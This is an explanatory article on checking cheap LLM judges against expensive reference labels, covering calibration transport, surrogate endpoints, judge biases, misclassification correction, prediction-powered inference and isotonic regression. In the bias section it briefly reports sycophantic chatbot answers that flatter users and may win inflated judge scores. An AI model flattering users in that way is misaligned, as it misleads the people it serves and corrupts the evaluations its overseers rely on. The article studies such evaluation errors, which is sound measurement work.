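# Checking cheap LLM judges against expensive labels: audits of whether a judge's calibration holds on a new model

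## What is being measured, and with what

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades the answers of other language models. When a team changes a prompt or model, it can generate a few thousand answers with the new version, have a judge score them all and compare the average with the old version's. The scores are useful only to the extent that they track something the team cares about, such as an expert's rating, the result of a software test or what users do next, and those measurements cost far more. Teams therefore usually buy the expensive measurement for a small sample, use that sample to estimate how judge scores relate to the measurement, and correct the judge scores for the remaining answers. Statisticians call this correction calibration. A transport audit checks whether a calibration from one model still holds on another.

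### Two measurements at two prices

The cheap judge is an inexpensive language model that gives every answer a score, S. The reference label, Y, is the expensive measurement that S should predict. Many papers call Y the oracle label, although it can be wrong. Y comes from the reference labeller, which may be a panel of experts, a set of unit tests (small programs that check whether code works), a record of user behaviour, or a stronger model.

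In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) had five models answer 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people chat with anonymous language models. They scored every answer with GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, and labelled it with GPT-5, a stronger and much larger one. A label cost about 16 times as much as a judge score. For a round 5,000 prompts, or 25,000 answers, labelling every answer cost $55.00 and scoring every answer cost $3.50. Labelling only 250 answers, 5% of one model's, cost $0.55, which brought the total with judge scores to $4.05. That total excludes the extra labels for auditing, which Landesberg and Narayan estimate would add roughly 10 to 20 percent at the start. Human ratings cost far more than GPT-5 labels, which were a fifth of a cent each, so sampling would save even more with human labellers.

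The choice of Y matters as much as its price, because a consistent judge does not make up for the wrong target. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) used 183 headline tests from the archive of Upworthy, a website that randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article. GPT-4o mini, another small OpenAI model, rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. Very little of the variation in those ratings was measurement noise. Yet changes in the rating explained only about 2% of the variation in changes in clicks, even after correcting for noise in both. Schultzberg knew that clarity and clicks were different and used the mismatch to distinguish precision from relevance.

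### The calibration map and the residual

Calibration starts with a baseline model, some of whose answers already have labels. Papers also call this the base, logging or reference policy, where a "policy" is a particular combination of model, prompt and settings. The target model is the new model, prompt or system version that the team wants to evaluate. In the Arena experiment, the baseline was Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The four targets were the same model run with a different random seed, the same model with another system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and an "unhelpful" version that gave deliberately poor and confusing answers.

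From the baseline's labelled answers the team fits a calibration map, a function f that turns a judge score into a predicted label. The map can be as plain as subtracting a constant. Landesberg and Narayan fit a rising curve, so that the correction can be larger at some scores than at others. For any answer with a label, the residual is the part that the prediction missed:

residual = Y − f(S)

A negative residual means that the answer was worse than its calibrated score suggested.

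In an invented example, the judge's scores on the baseline model average 0.85 and the reference labels average 0.72, so the team subtracts 0.13 from every judge score. The judge's scores on the new model average 0.90, or 0.77 after the correction. The team then buys reference labels for a random sample of the new model's answers, and those labels average 0.65.

| | Average judge score | After subtracting 0.13 | Average reference label | Mean residual |
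|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline model | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| New model | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.65 | −0.12 |

The figure of 0.77 estimates a level, meaning a model's absolute average reference label, and it is 0.12 too high. The team may also have wanted a comparison, meaning the difference or ordering between two models, regardless of either level. The comparison is also wrong, since the new model is 0.05 ahead by judge score but 0.07 behind by label. Calibration did not prevent this because it subtracted the same constant from both averages, which left the gap between them unchanged.

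Comparing two models requires less of a judge than measuring either model's level, because an error that is the same for both cancels out. The judge's scores were 0.13 too high for the baseline and 0.25 too high for the new model. Had they been 0.25 too high for both, the raw gap would have been exactly right, even though both raw levels were badly off. Even a small difference between the two errors can make the comparison wrong. Schultzberg gives the example of a pass/fail judge that passes 90% of good answers and fails 95% of bad ones. If those rates hold for both the old and new versions, a true improvement of 2.0 percentage points is measured as 1.7, which is too small but has the right sign. If the judge instead passes only 87% of the new version's good answers, and 65% of that version's answers are good, the new version's pass rate drops by 0.03 × 65, or 1.95 points, and the measured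 change becomes −0.25 points. Scoring more answers would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

For levels the requirement follows from the definition of the residual. Averaged over all of a model's answers,

average of Y = average of f(S) + average residual.

The calibrated average equals the true level exactly when the mean residual is zero, which follows from arithmetic without any assumptions. A calibration map fitted on the baseline transports to the target model when its mean residual there is zero. The fitting procedure makes the mean residual zero, or very nearly zero, on the baseline, but nothing does so on the target. The only direct way to check is to label some of the target's own answers, which a transport audit does on a small random sample.

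### Identical prompts, different answers

A fitted map can fail when the prompts change, for example when users start asking about tax law instead of recipes. Researchers call this distribution shift. The map can also fail to transport to a new model on the same prompts, because the new model writes different kinds of answers.

The numbers above can arise in this way. Suppose the judge scores padded answers 0.25 too high and plain answers 0.05 too high. The baseline pads 40% of its answers, so its average error is 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.13, which is the constant the team subtracts. The new model pads all of its answers, so its average error is 0.25. The correction is then off by 0.12 because it was based on the baseline's mix of answers, even though the prompts, the judge and its error on each kind of answer are the same. Other traits could have this effect too, and Landesberg and Narayan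 also name style and a judge's preference for its own output.

In Landesberg and Narayan's experiment, all five models answered the same prompts. The baseline's calibration map passed the audit on three of the four target models. It failed on the unhelpful model, where the calibrated scores were 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers built that model to break the map, so the result doesn't show how often an ordinary upgrade would break it.

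New prompts may or may not make the map from scores to labels wrong. The map stays correct if the average label at each score stays the same, so that answers scored 0.80, for example, still have an average label of 0.67. This is true even if high scores become rarer or more common.

### Confidence intervals and coverage

All these averages come from samples, and another sample would give slightly different ones. A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that expresses this uncertainty. If somebody repeated the whole experiment many times, a method for computing 95% confidence intervals should give intervals that contain the true value about 95 times in 100. Coverage is the share of intervals that do contain it. If coverage is 60% instead of 95%, the intervals are too narrow or centered in the wrong place.

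Confidence intervals computed from raw judge scores can miss the true value badly, because their width depends on the spread of the scores and the number of answers but not on the gap between score and label. With 5,000 answers and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.2, the 95% interval around the new model's 0.90 runs from about 0.894 to 0.906, while the average label was 0.65. Landesberg and Narayan repeated their experiment with 50 random seeds, and none of the raw-score intervals contained the true value, which here means the average GPT-5 label. Intervals that corrected for the judge's bias and allowed for uncertainty in the map contained it about 95% of the time. These coverage figures exclude the unhelpful model, whose calibration was meant to fail, so the 95% applies to models on which the map transports.

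### Surrogate endpoints

Medicine faced the same problem decades before language models did. A trial that measures deaths needs many patients and many years, so researchers often measure something quicker, such as whether a tumour shrinks, as a surrogate endpoint. In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989), the statistician Ross Prentice argued that a good correlation with the outcome of interest, the common reason for accepting a surrogate, was not enough. He required that a test for any treatment effect on the surrogate also be a valid test for an effect on the true endpoint. To make this workable, he proposed the criterion that once the surrogate is known, knowing which treatment the patient received must not improve the prediction of the true endpoint. The surrogate must also provide some information about that endpoint.

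For judges, Prentice's criterion requires two answers with the same score to have the same expected label, whichever model wrote them. Transport is a weaker condition that requires only a mean residual of zero, so scores can be too high on some of the target's answers if they are too low on others by enough to compensate. Prentice's criterion has been hard to use even in medicine, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for trial designers, rates it as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

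Prentice also pointed out that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may be a valid surrogate for heart disease when a trial compares drugs that lower blood pressure, but it is unlikely to be valid for drugs that lower cholesterol, which protect the heart in a different way. Similarly, a judge checked on one model's answers may not be valid for another model's answers.

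In the worst case, called the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate and patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes, yet the treatment does harm. Landesberg and Narayan, drawing on 2013 work by Tyler VanderWeele, note that this can happen even when the correlation is high. One cause is that the treatment also affects the outcome without going through the surrogate, as when a cancer drug shrinks tumours but is toxic enough to kill. Another is a hidden factor that affects both the surrogate and the outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives an example from digital products, where a change raises short-term engagement overall but lowers long-term retention. The invented example with 0.85 and 0.90 fits this pattern, because higher scores may well go with better labels within each model,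 yet the model with the higher average score is worse.

Economists later combined several surrogates into one prediction. The surrogate index of Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, is the expected long-term outcome given a person's short-term outcomes and background. It draws on two sets of data. One is an experiment that records treatment and short-term outcomes; the other records short-term and long-term outcomes without the treatment. The method has three requirements:

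- treatment in the experiment is as good as random once the analyst adjusts for background;
- the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term ones, which is Prentice's criterion again;
- short-term outcomes predict long-term ones in the same way in both sets of data.

Athey and colleagues tried it on a Californian job-training programme. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and learned the index from three others. Using six quarters of data, their estimate came close to the programme's effect on employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller. They could check this only because they had Riverside's long-term results. In the ordinary two-sample setting, nobody observes treatment and long-term outcome for the same people, and they say the second requirement then has no testable implications. They suggest building a library of indices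 that have matched long-term results in past studies.

The calibration map is a surrogate index with the judge score in place of the short-term outcomes. Landesberg and Narayan also collect some reference labels on every target model, so that a team can test whether the map is right on average there, whereas the economists usually had to assume it. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) found the same need in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, which studies language models as stand-ins for human participants in randomised product tests. On Upworthy headlines, the models' raw responses recovered only 39% of the headlines' effect on people, and calibration against human data closed the gap. But they concluded that, in general, nobody can verify such an estimate for a new intervention without human outcomes.

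## How scores from LLM judges go wrong

The simplest calibration map uses only the judge's score, so two answers with the same score always get the same prediction. This limits the errors it can correct. If a judge is too generous by the same amount everywhere, the map can subtract the excess. If the score hardly varies with the reference label, no map can supply the missing information. If the error depends on which model wrote the answer, a map fitted on the baseline model can be wrong for the next model even when it is right for the baseline.

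### Constant errors

The easiest error to remove is a judge scoring every answer too high by the same amount. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured this error for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a low-cost Google model, on HelpSteer2, a public collection of chatbot answers with ratings for five qualities. The reference labels were the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores for the same answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, Flash-Lite rated helpfulness 0.13 too high on average. Subtracting a constant removed most of the error. Corrections fitted on 600 answers brought the average error on another 600 close to zero for all five qualities.

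A judge may also use a different range from the reference labeller. If the reference labels run from 0.4 to 0.8 while the judge's scores run from 0 to 1, the map f(S) = 0.4 + 0.4 × S converts the judge's scores to the reference scale. If the stretching is uneven, the map can be a curve instead of a straight line. The judge can be inaccurate, as long as it is wrong in the same way about every model's answers. Li's test could not show whether this holds, because both batches of 600 came from the same collection.

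### Scores that barely track the label

Li's results for the five qualities show how much a cheap judge's usefulness can vary between questions. In the table, the slope is how much the predicted label rises when the score rises by one unit. The last column gives the fall in root mean squared error, a measure of the typical error on a single answer.

| Quality | Average error of the cheap judge | Correlation with the reference label | Slope | Fall in typical error after correction |
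|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +0.13 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 19% |
| Correctness | +0.01 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 6% |
| Coherence | −0.02 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 16% |
| Complexity | +0.16 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 54% |
| Verbosity | +0.22 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 49% |

The last column shows a much larger improvement from calibration for verbosity than for helpfulness, but the verbosity scores started much further off, and calibration mostly replaced them with something close to the average label. The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in labels that a straight line through the scores explains, is about 66% for helpfulness and 5% for verbosity. Helpfulness scores are therefore a usable stand-in for the larger model's scores once calibration has removed their upward bias. Verbosity scores are not, and Li concludes that verbosity needs the expensive judge.

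A nearly flat calibration map can also give the wrong average when the model changes. Suppose the judge's score carries no information about the label, and the baseline model's average label is 0.60. The best map then predicts 0.60 for every answer. If a new model's true average is 0.45, its calibrated average will still be 0.60, and the mean residual will be −0.15. With a flat map, transport holds only if the new model has the same average label as the baseline.

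Li's reference labels came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the table shows how well a small Gemini model reproduces a larger one's scores, and people might disagree with both. The reference labels also seem less reliable for verbosity. When Li had Gemini 3.5 Flash score the same answers, its scores correlated with 3.1 Pro's at 0.88 for helpfulness but only 0.46 for verbosity. Some of the small model's weakness on verbosity may therefore come from the question, since even the stronger judges answer it differently.

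A judge can lose almost all of its resolution. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had several judges score research proposals based on machine-learning conference submissions, for which they had reviewers' ratings and confirmed flaws. Mistral-Small 3.2, an open-weight model, gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score. Its average scores for sound and flawed proposals differed by 0.24 standard deviations, down from 0.73 for version 3.1.

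The newer model still wrote a specific justification for each proposal. When Zhang and Yang asked it to list defects without giving a score, the number of defects separated flawed proposals from sound ones by 0.55 standard deviations, a difference its scores had not reflected. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in scores, and the same model discriminated normally on code reviews. A team with this problem can try another prompt or count defects instead of asking for a score. A better calibration map would not help, because 93% of the scores it received would be identical.

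### Errors that depend on which model wrote the answer

The same judge can have good resolution on one model's answers and very little on another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions with known answers. Two small models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions, and a judge marked each answer right or wrong. Fiedler summarised the judge's quality with Youden's J:

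J = share of right answers that the judge passes + share of wrong answers that it fails − 1

J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes right and wrong answers at the same rate. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, and the 95% interval for the Gemma figure included zero. A J of 0.09 could mean, for example, that the judge passes 60% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones. On mathematics the two figures were closer, 0.52 and 0.40, and the interval for their difference included zero.

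A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, showed the same pattern in biology, with 0.53 for Qwen's answers and 0.18 for Gemma's. A family relationship between the judge and the model it grades can't explain the gap, because Mistral Large is related to neither model. The gap matters when someone tries to save money by estimating the judge's error rates once and using them for both models. In biology, this shortcut ranked the two models in the wrong order, with a confidence interval that excluded the true difference.

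Youden's J shows that a judge's errors differ between two models, but not which trait of the answers causes the difference. Researchers have proposed several traits, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Preference for longer answers is the bias that researchers have studied most in LLM judges. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for long-winded chatbots, traces the finding to work from 2023 and 2024 in which GPT-4 favoured longer answers of comparable quality. It also describes a proposed explanation that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. If so, the preference is partly justified, and it becomes an error when the extra words are padding.

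*Judging the Judges* (2026) compared judges on pairs of answers in which one had been lengthened with filler. On a measure where positive values mean a preference for the longer answer, Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash and Llama scored between +0.24 and +0.44. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude leaned towards shorter answers at −0.12. A team therefore can't assume which way its own judge leans without testing it.

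*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found less evidence of length bias. Across 21 judges on MT-Bench, a benchmark of paired answers with human preferences, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, including the newest. These results need not conflict. The MT-Bench answers come from different models and vary in quality as well as length, so the correlation does not isolate the effect of padding.

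Whether a judge's bias upsets its calibration on a new model depends on whether the models differ in the trait the judge favours. *AudioJudge* (2025), a study of models that judge spoken answers, found that every judge favoured longer answers among pairs that people had rated equal. The judges' ranking of the competing systems still correlated above 0.9 with the human ranking. The bias affected mainly close calls, about a fifth of the data, and no system benefited more than the others.

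A judge that compares two answers in one prompt has position bias if its verdict depends on which answer comes first. Researchers have known about this bias since at least 2023. Norman and colleagues showed judges each pair in both orders and measured how far the share of wins for one position was from 0.5. The difference was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B (April 2025), which picked the answer in one position about 69% of the time. Newer models were not always less biased. The difference was 0.083 for GPT-5.4 (March 2026) and 0.045 for the older GPT-4o.

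Position bias is large but easy to handle. Showing every pair in both orders gives each model the same advantage, so the bias cancels. The error depends on which model wrote the answer only if the test consistently puts the new model's answer in the same position. Position bias doesn't arise when a judge scores one answer at a time.

Self-preference is harder to remove, because a team cannot swap the author of an answer. A judge may score text higher when it resembles what the judge would have written, and may miss mistakes it would make itself. In Landesberg and Narayan's experiment on code, calibrated scores from GPT-4o mini (July 2024) were 0.065 too high when it judged its own answers. Zhang and Yang point to 2025 work by Dawei Li and colleagues on "preference leakage", where a judge favours models related to it. A small model may therefore favour a larger model from the same family,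 despite the difference in size.

There is less evidence on sycophancy. An answer that agrees with the user and praises the question can get a high score from a judge even if it is of little use. Landesberg and Narayan say this could make cheap scores rank models in the wrong order, and mention that chatbots often reply "You're absolutely right!", but they do not measure the effect. A direct test would need pairs of answers that differ only in flattery, with reference labels from people who can tell whether the advice is good.

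An overconfident answer could mislead a judge in a similar way if the judge treats an assured tone as a sign of correctness. In a related test, Zhang and Yang took proposals without known flaws and attached short, authoritative lists of other proposals' defects. These irrelevant lists lowered the scores from both versions of Qwen and Gemma that they tested. The average drop was 0.95 points for Qwen 3.5 and 0.30 points for the newer Qwen 3.6. Because the experimenters added the misleading text, the test shows that confident text can change a judge's scores, but it doesn't measure how much an overconfident author would gain.

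### Replacing the judge

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested larger models and newer releases as two ways to get a better judge. They compared four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of the Chinese company MiniMax's M2 series. All eight judges worked on the same four datasets, three with pairs of answers and one with answers graded individually.

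Only the step from the smallest Qwen3 to the 4-billion-parameter version clearly helped. It raised accuracy on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading answer pairs, from 46% to 62%, and it also helped on Chatbot Arena. No other step made a significant difference on any dataset after correction for the number of tests. Accuracy on the paired datasets differed by at most 2.2 percentage points between neighbouring MiniMax releases. On PandaLM, another set of paired answers, the largest Qwen3 was no more accurate than the smallest (77% against 78%).

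No judge was best on every dataset. When Yang and colleagues added two reference judges from other companies, GLM-5.1 led on LLMBar, MiniMax-M2.7 on PandaLM and mimo-v2-pro on Chatbot Arena. A team that picks its judge from a general leaderboard may therefore pick the wrong one for its own task.

Known biases were smaller in more capable judges. On LLMBar, the smallest Qwen3 changed 32.0% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, while the MiniMax judges changed between 11.7% and 14.7%. MiniMax-M2.7, from March 2026, still changed about one in seven. Yang and colleagues also added a harmless padding string to answers, and their measure of length bias was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 and about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges. Across the eight judges, accuracy and the rate of position flips had a correlation of −0.957, but this comes from one dataset and two model families, so it does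 not show that greater capability caused the improvement.

Asking a judge several times and taking the majority verdict does not solve the problem, because the judge tends to repeat its mistakes. For the smallest Qwen3 on LLMBar, five votes raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Combining different judges also helped less than it would have if their errors were independent. Debates between judges appeared to help much more, with a gain of 32 percentage points when the smallest Qwen3 was paired with GLM-5.1. But the software counted any unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for the first answer and did not record how often this happened, so Yang and colleagues do not credit the gain to the debate.

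A new version of the same judge can also shift its scores up or down overall. On Zhang and Yang's proposals, Qwen 3.6 was about 0.33 standard deviations more lenient than Qwen 3.5, while GPT-5.5 was 0.73 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4. A new map from scores to labels can correct this shift if the order of the answers stays the same, but the order often changed. When Qwen 3.6 replaced 3.5, 37% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. Running the same version twice would have changed about 25%, so the new version added about 12 percentage points. The move from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 added 35 points beyond the change expected from a rerun.

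Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 judge calls before a team adopts a new version of a judge. If the new version gives most items the same score, the team should not use it. If it ranks the items in a different order than the old version did, the team should score everything again. If only the scale has shifted, the team should recalibrate. Zhang and Yang fixed the thresholds after seeing some of their data, so the real test of the rule was on two later pairs of commercial models. The rule indicated a shift in scale for both pairs, and a larger rescoring confirmed this for the GPT pair.

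A team that switches to a new judge can refit the calibration map without new reference labels, because the labels belong to the answers. The new judge scores the answers that are already labelled, and the team pays only for the judge calls. Fiedler notes that LangChain and Microsoft already advise rerunning a new judge on the same human-labelled data. A new target model does require new labels, because nobody has labelled its answers yet.

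### Why a high correlation is not enough

People who validate a judge commonly report its correlation or agreement with human ratings. Correlation doesn't detect constant errors, because adding 0.2 to every score leaves it unchanged. It can also be high when the judge gets the comparison between two models wrong, as in this invented example with four answers from each model.

| | Reference labels | Judge scores | Average label | Average score |
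|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.50, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 | 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Model B | 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

Within each model's answers, the judge ranks the answers perfectly and the correlation is 1. Across all eight answers the correlation is 0.80, about the same as Li's figure for helpfulness. Yet the judge scores model B 0.05 above model A when B is actually 0.10 below, because it adds 0.05 to each of model A's scores and 0.20 to each of model B's. The correlation within one model's answers doesn't show this difference.

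A judge can rank models correctly and still get their average scores wrong. In Landesberg and Narayan's main experiment, the raw judge scores put pairs of models in the right order 90.9% of the time, but their confidence intervals all missed the true average. Even the 90.9% is inflated, because four of the ten possible pairs included the unhelpful model, which should be easy to place last.

Choosing between two versions of a product is usually harder than telling a good model from a bad one. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) found that every judge they tested correlated poorly with human judgments when the models being compared performed similarly. A judge can have a high correlation because it separates good models from bad ones, and still be of little help in evaluating an upgrade that changes quality by a point or two.

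Agreement also depends on the mix of answers in the validation set. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) studied models that judge answers about images. These judges tend to favour the more informative answer even when it is wrong. In the original data, the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised that share to 50% by removing some of the other pairs, the same judges' accuracy fell to just above chance. A new model that writes detailed but mistaken answers would change the mix in the same direction.

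Human ratings can follow superficial features, so a judge can match the ratings for the wrong reasons. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) gave simple predictors only the surface form of the answers in five public datasets. These predictors reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. The paper proposes testing a judge with small edits instead. The verdict should stay the same when an edit leaves quality unchanged and change when an edit alters it. Both tests are necessary, since a judge that always gave the same verdict would pass the first.

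Some agreement also arises by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how far agreement exceeds the level expected from how often each rater uses each label, as a share of the maximum possible excess. For Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) on MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues report raw agreement of 85% but a kappa of 0.51. Part of the gap may arise because the raw figure excludes ties in the human ratings. Rankings also varied by benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, where the labels record objective correctness rather than preference.

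Repeating the test does not expose a stable bias, because a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored above 0.95 for consistency with their own earlier verdicts, yet they had the two largest position biases of the 21 judges.

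## Converting judge scores into estimates of the reference label

A team that has labelled a few hundred answers can use them to turn thousands of judge scores into an estimate of the average reference label. If the judge only passes or fails each answer, the team can estimate how often it wrongly passes or wrongly fails an answer, then solve for the true pass rate. If the judge gives a number, the team can correct the judge's average score by its average error on the labelled answers, or fit a curve from scores to labels. The methods differ in precision, and with some judges a corrected estimate is less precise than averaging the labels alone.

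### Misclassification correction

William Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to LLM judges. In its basic form, both the judge and the reference labeller mark each answer as right or wrong.

Sensitivity is the share of right answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails. The judge's pass rate combines the right answers it passes with the wrong answers it lets through:

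pass rate = sensitivity × accuracy + (1 − specificity) × (1 − accuracy)

Solving for the accuracy gives

accuracy = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Lee and colleagues use the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If 60% of a model's answers are right, the judge passes 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 66% of all its answers. The correction recovers the true figure, since (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.60. If 90% of a model's answers are right, the judge passes only 84%. The raw pass rate is too high for models below 75% accuracy and too low for models above it. The true difference of 30 points between these two models therefore appears as 18 points.

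The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is Youden's J. It is 0.6 for this judge, so the correction multiplies any error in the pass rate by 1/0.6. If chance raises the pass rate from 66% to 68%, the corrected accuracy rises from 60% to 63.3%. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.5 has a J of only 0.1. It would pass 56% of the same answers, and if chance raised that to 58%, the corrected accuracy would rise from 60% to 80%. When sensitivity and specificity add up to exactly 1, J is 0 and the accuracy can't be calculated from the pass rate.

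Errors in the estimated sensitivity and specificity grow in the same way. The variance of the corrected figure (the square of its standard error, or typical sampling error) therefore rises with 1/J², as Fiedler notes, citing the medical literature. Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's biology answers, which would multiply every sampling error by about 11.

The number of labels limits the precision, because more judge calls reduce the error in the pass rate but not in the sensitivity and specificity. Lee and colleagues estimate that about 200 labels, split evenly between right and wrong answers, give an interval narrower than 10 percentage points when their example judge passes 30% of answers. This case is favourable because the judge would pass 30% even if every answer were wrong, so the estimated accuracy is zero and the interval can't extend below it. At a true accuracy of 60%, an interval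 that narrow requires about 560 labels by their variance formula.

An uneven split can reduce this number. If most of a model's answers are right, an error in the sensitivity matters more than one in the specificity, so the team should label more right answers than wrong ones. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about 10 answers of each kind first and using the results to divide the rest of the budget. This works only if the team can choose how many right and wrong answers go into its labelled set.

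The method is attractive mainly because a team could reuse the judge's error rates for every new model. On the biology questions, reusing them ranked Gemma and Qwen in the wrong order because the rates differed between the two models. Fiedler also simulated two models whose true accuracies differed by 5 points and applied one model's error rates to both. When J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the raw one, and the corrected intervals contained the true difference less often.

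### Prediction-powered inference

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference, or PPI, in 2023. It does not require separate estimates of the judge's two error rates. The team labels a random sample of the model's answers and adds the judge's average error on that sample to its average score on everything:

estimate = average of S over all answers + average of (Y − S) over the labelled answers

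Suppose the judge's scores average 0.80 over 5,000 answers. The 100 labelled answers have an average score of 0.78 and an average label of 0.65, so the average error is −0.13 and the estimate is 0.80 − 0.13 = 0.67. This is 0.02 higher than the estimate from the labels alone, because the judge's scores show that the labelled answers happened to be slightly worse than the rest.

The prediction-powered inference (PPI) estimate is right on average if the labelled answers are a random sample of the evaluated model's answers. A bad judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. If the labels have a standard deviation of 0.25, the average of 100 labels has a standard error of 0.025. If the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.15, PPI reduces the standard error to about 0.015. If the errors vary more than the labels do, PPI is less precise than using the labels alone.

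A later version, PPI++, avoids this problem by giving the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = average label + λ × (average score of all answers − average score of the labelled answers)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. When there are many more scores than labels, the best λ is roughly the slope of the line that predicts labels from scores. Li's slopes of 0.87 for helpfulness and 0.28 for verbosity would therefore be close to the best values.

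Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods mathematically and proved that PPI has a smaller variance than misclassification correction in large samples. The size of the difference depends on the judge. For the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, a true accuracy of 60%, 200 randomly chosen labels and a very large number of judge verdicts, their formulas give these standard errors:

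| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0.035 |
| Misclassification correction | 0.044 |
| PPI | 0.030 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 0.027 |

Misclassification correction is the least precise method here, and a team with these 200 labels would get a better estimate by averaging them and ignoring the judge. The correction makes more sense when the labels come from earlier work and the new model has none. PPI doesn't work then, because it requires labels on the new model's own answers.

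For right-or-wrong labels, Chen and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, no method can beat PPI++ with the best weight in large samples. For scores on a scale, a curve can do better than a straight line.

### Isotonic calibration

Landesberg and Narayan fit their calibration map by isotonic regression, which finds the curve that fits the labels most closely without ever falling as the judge's score rises. The procedure sorts the labelled answers by score. Wherever a label is lower than the one before it, the procedure replaces both with their average, and it repeats this until the values no longer fall.

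In this invented example with five labelled answers, only the labels 0.50 and 0.40 are out of order, so both become 0.45:

| Score | Label | Fitted value | Prediction with this answer left out | Label minus that prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.450 | −0.150 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.350 | +0.150 |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.600 | −0.200 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.575 | +0.125 |
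| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.000 |
| Average | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.535 | −0.015 |

The labels and the fitted values both average 0.52. Isotonic regression always preserves the mean, because replacing neighbouring values with their average does not change their total. The residuals on the answers used for fitting therefore average exactly zero, even if the curve predicts poorly on other answers.

To get informative residuals, Landesberg and Narayan predict each labelled answer with a map fitted without it. The last two columns do this one answer at a time, with straight lines between the fitted points. In practice they divide the labelled prompts into a few groups, called folds, and leave out one fold at a time. The full estimate is

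estimate = average of f(S) over all answers + average out-of-fold residual

If the fitted curve averages 0.560 over several thousand answers, the estimate in this example is 0.560 − 0.015 = 0.545.

This formula has the same structure as PPI, but uses calibrated scores instead of raw ones. The residual term corrects the judge's average error on the new model if the labels come from that model. If all the labels come from the baseline model, the term corrects only for imperfect fitting and can't be used to detect that the map is wrong for the new model.

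Landesberg and Narayan's recommended version also uses the length of the answer. It combines score and length into a single index with a smooth function, then ranks the answers by that index and fits the isotonic curve to the ranks. If a long answer and a short one both score 0.80, a map based on the score alone gives them the same prediction. If long answers with that score have tended to get lower labels than short ones, the recommended version gives the long answer a lower index and usually a lower prediction.

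Isotonic regression has no information outside the range of scores it was fitted on. If no labelled answer scored above 0.90, an answer that scores 0.97 gets the same prediction as one that scores 0.90. Landesberg and Narayan treat it as a warning sign when more than 5% of a new model's scores fall outside the labelled range.

### Intervals that allow for an uncertain map

A different sample of labels would have produced a different curve. The calibrated average therefore has two sources of error, the choice of prompts and the choice of labelled answers:

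total variance = variance from the prompts + variance from the fitted map

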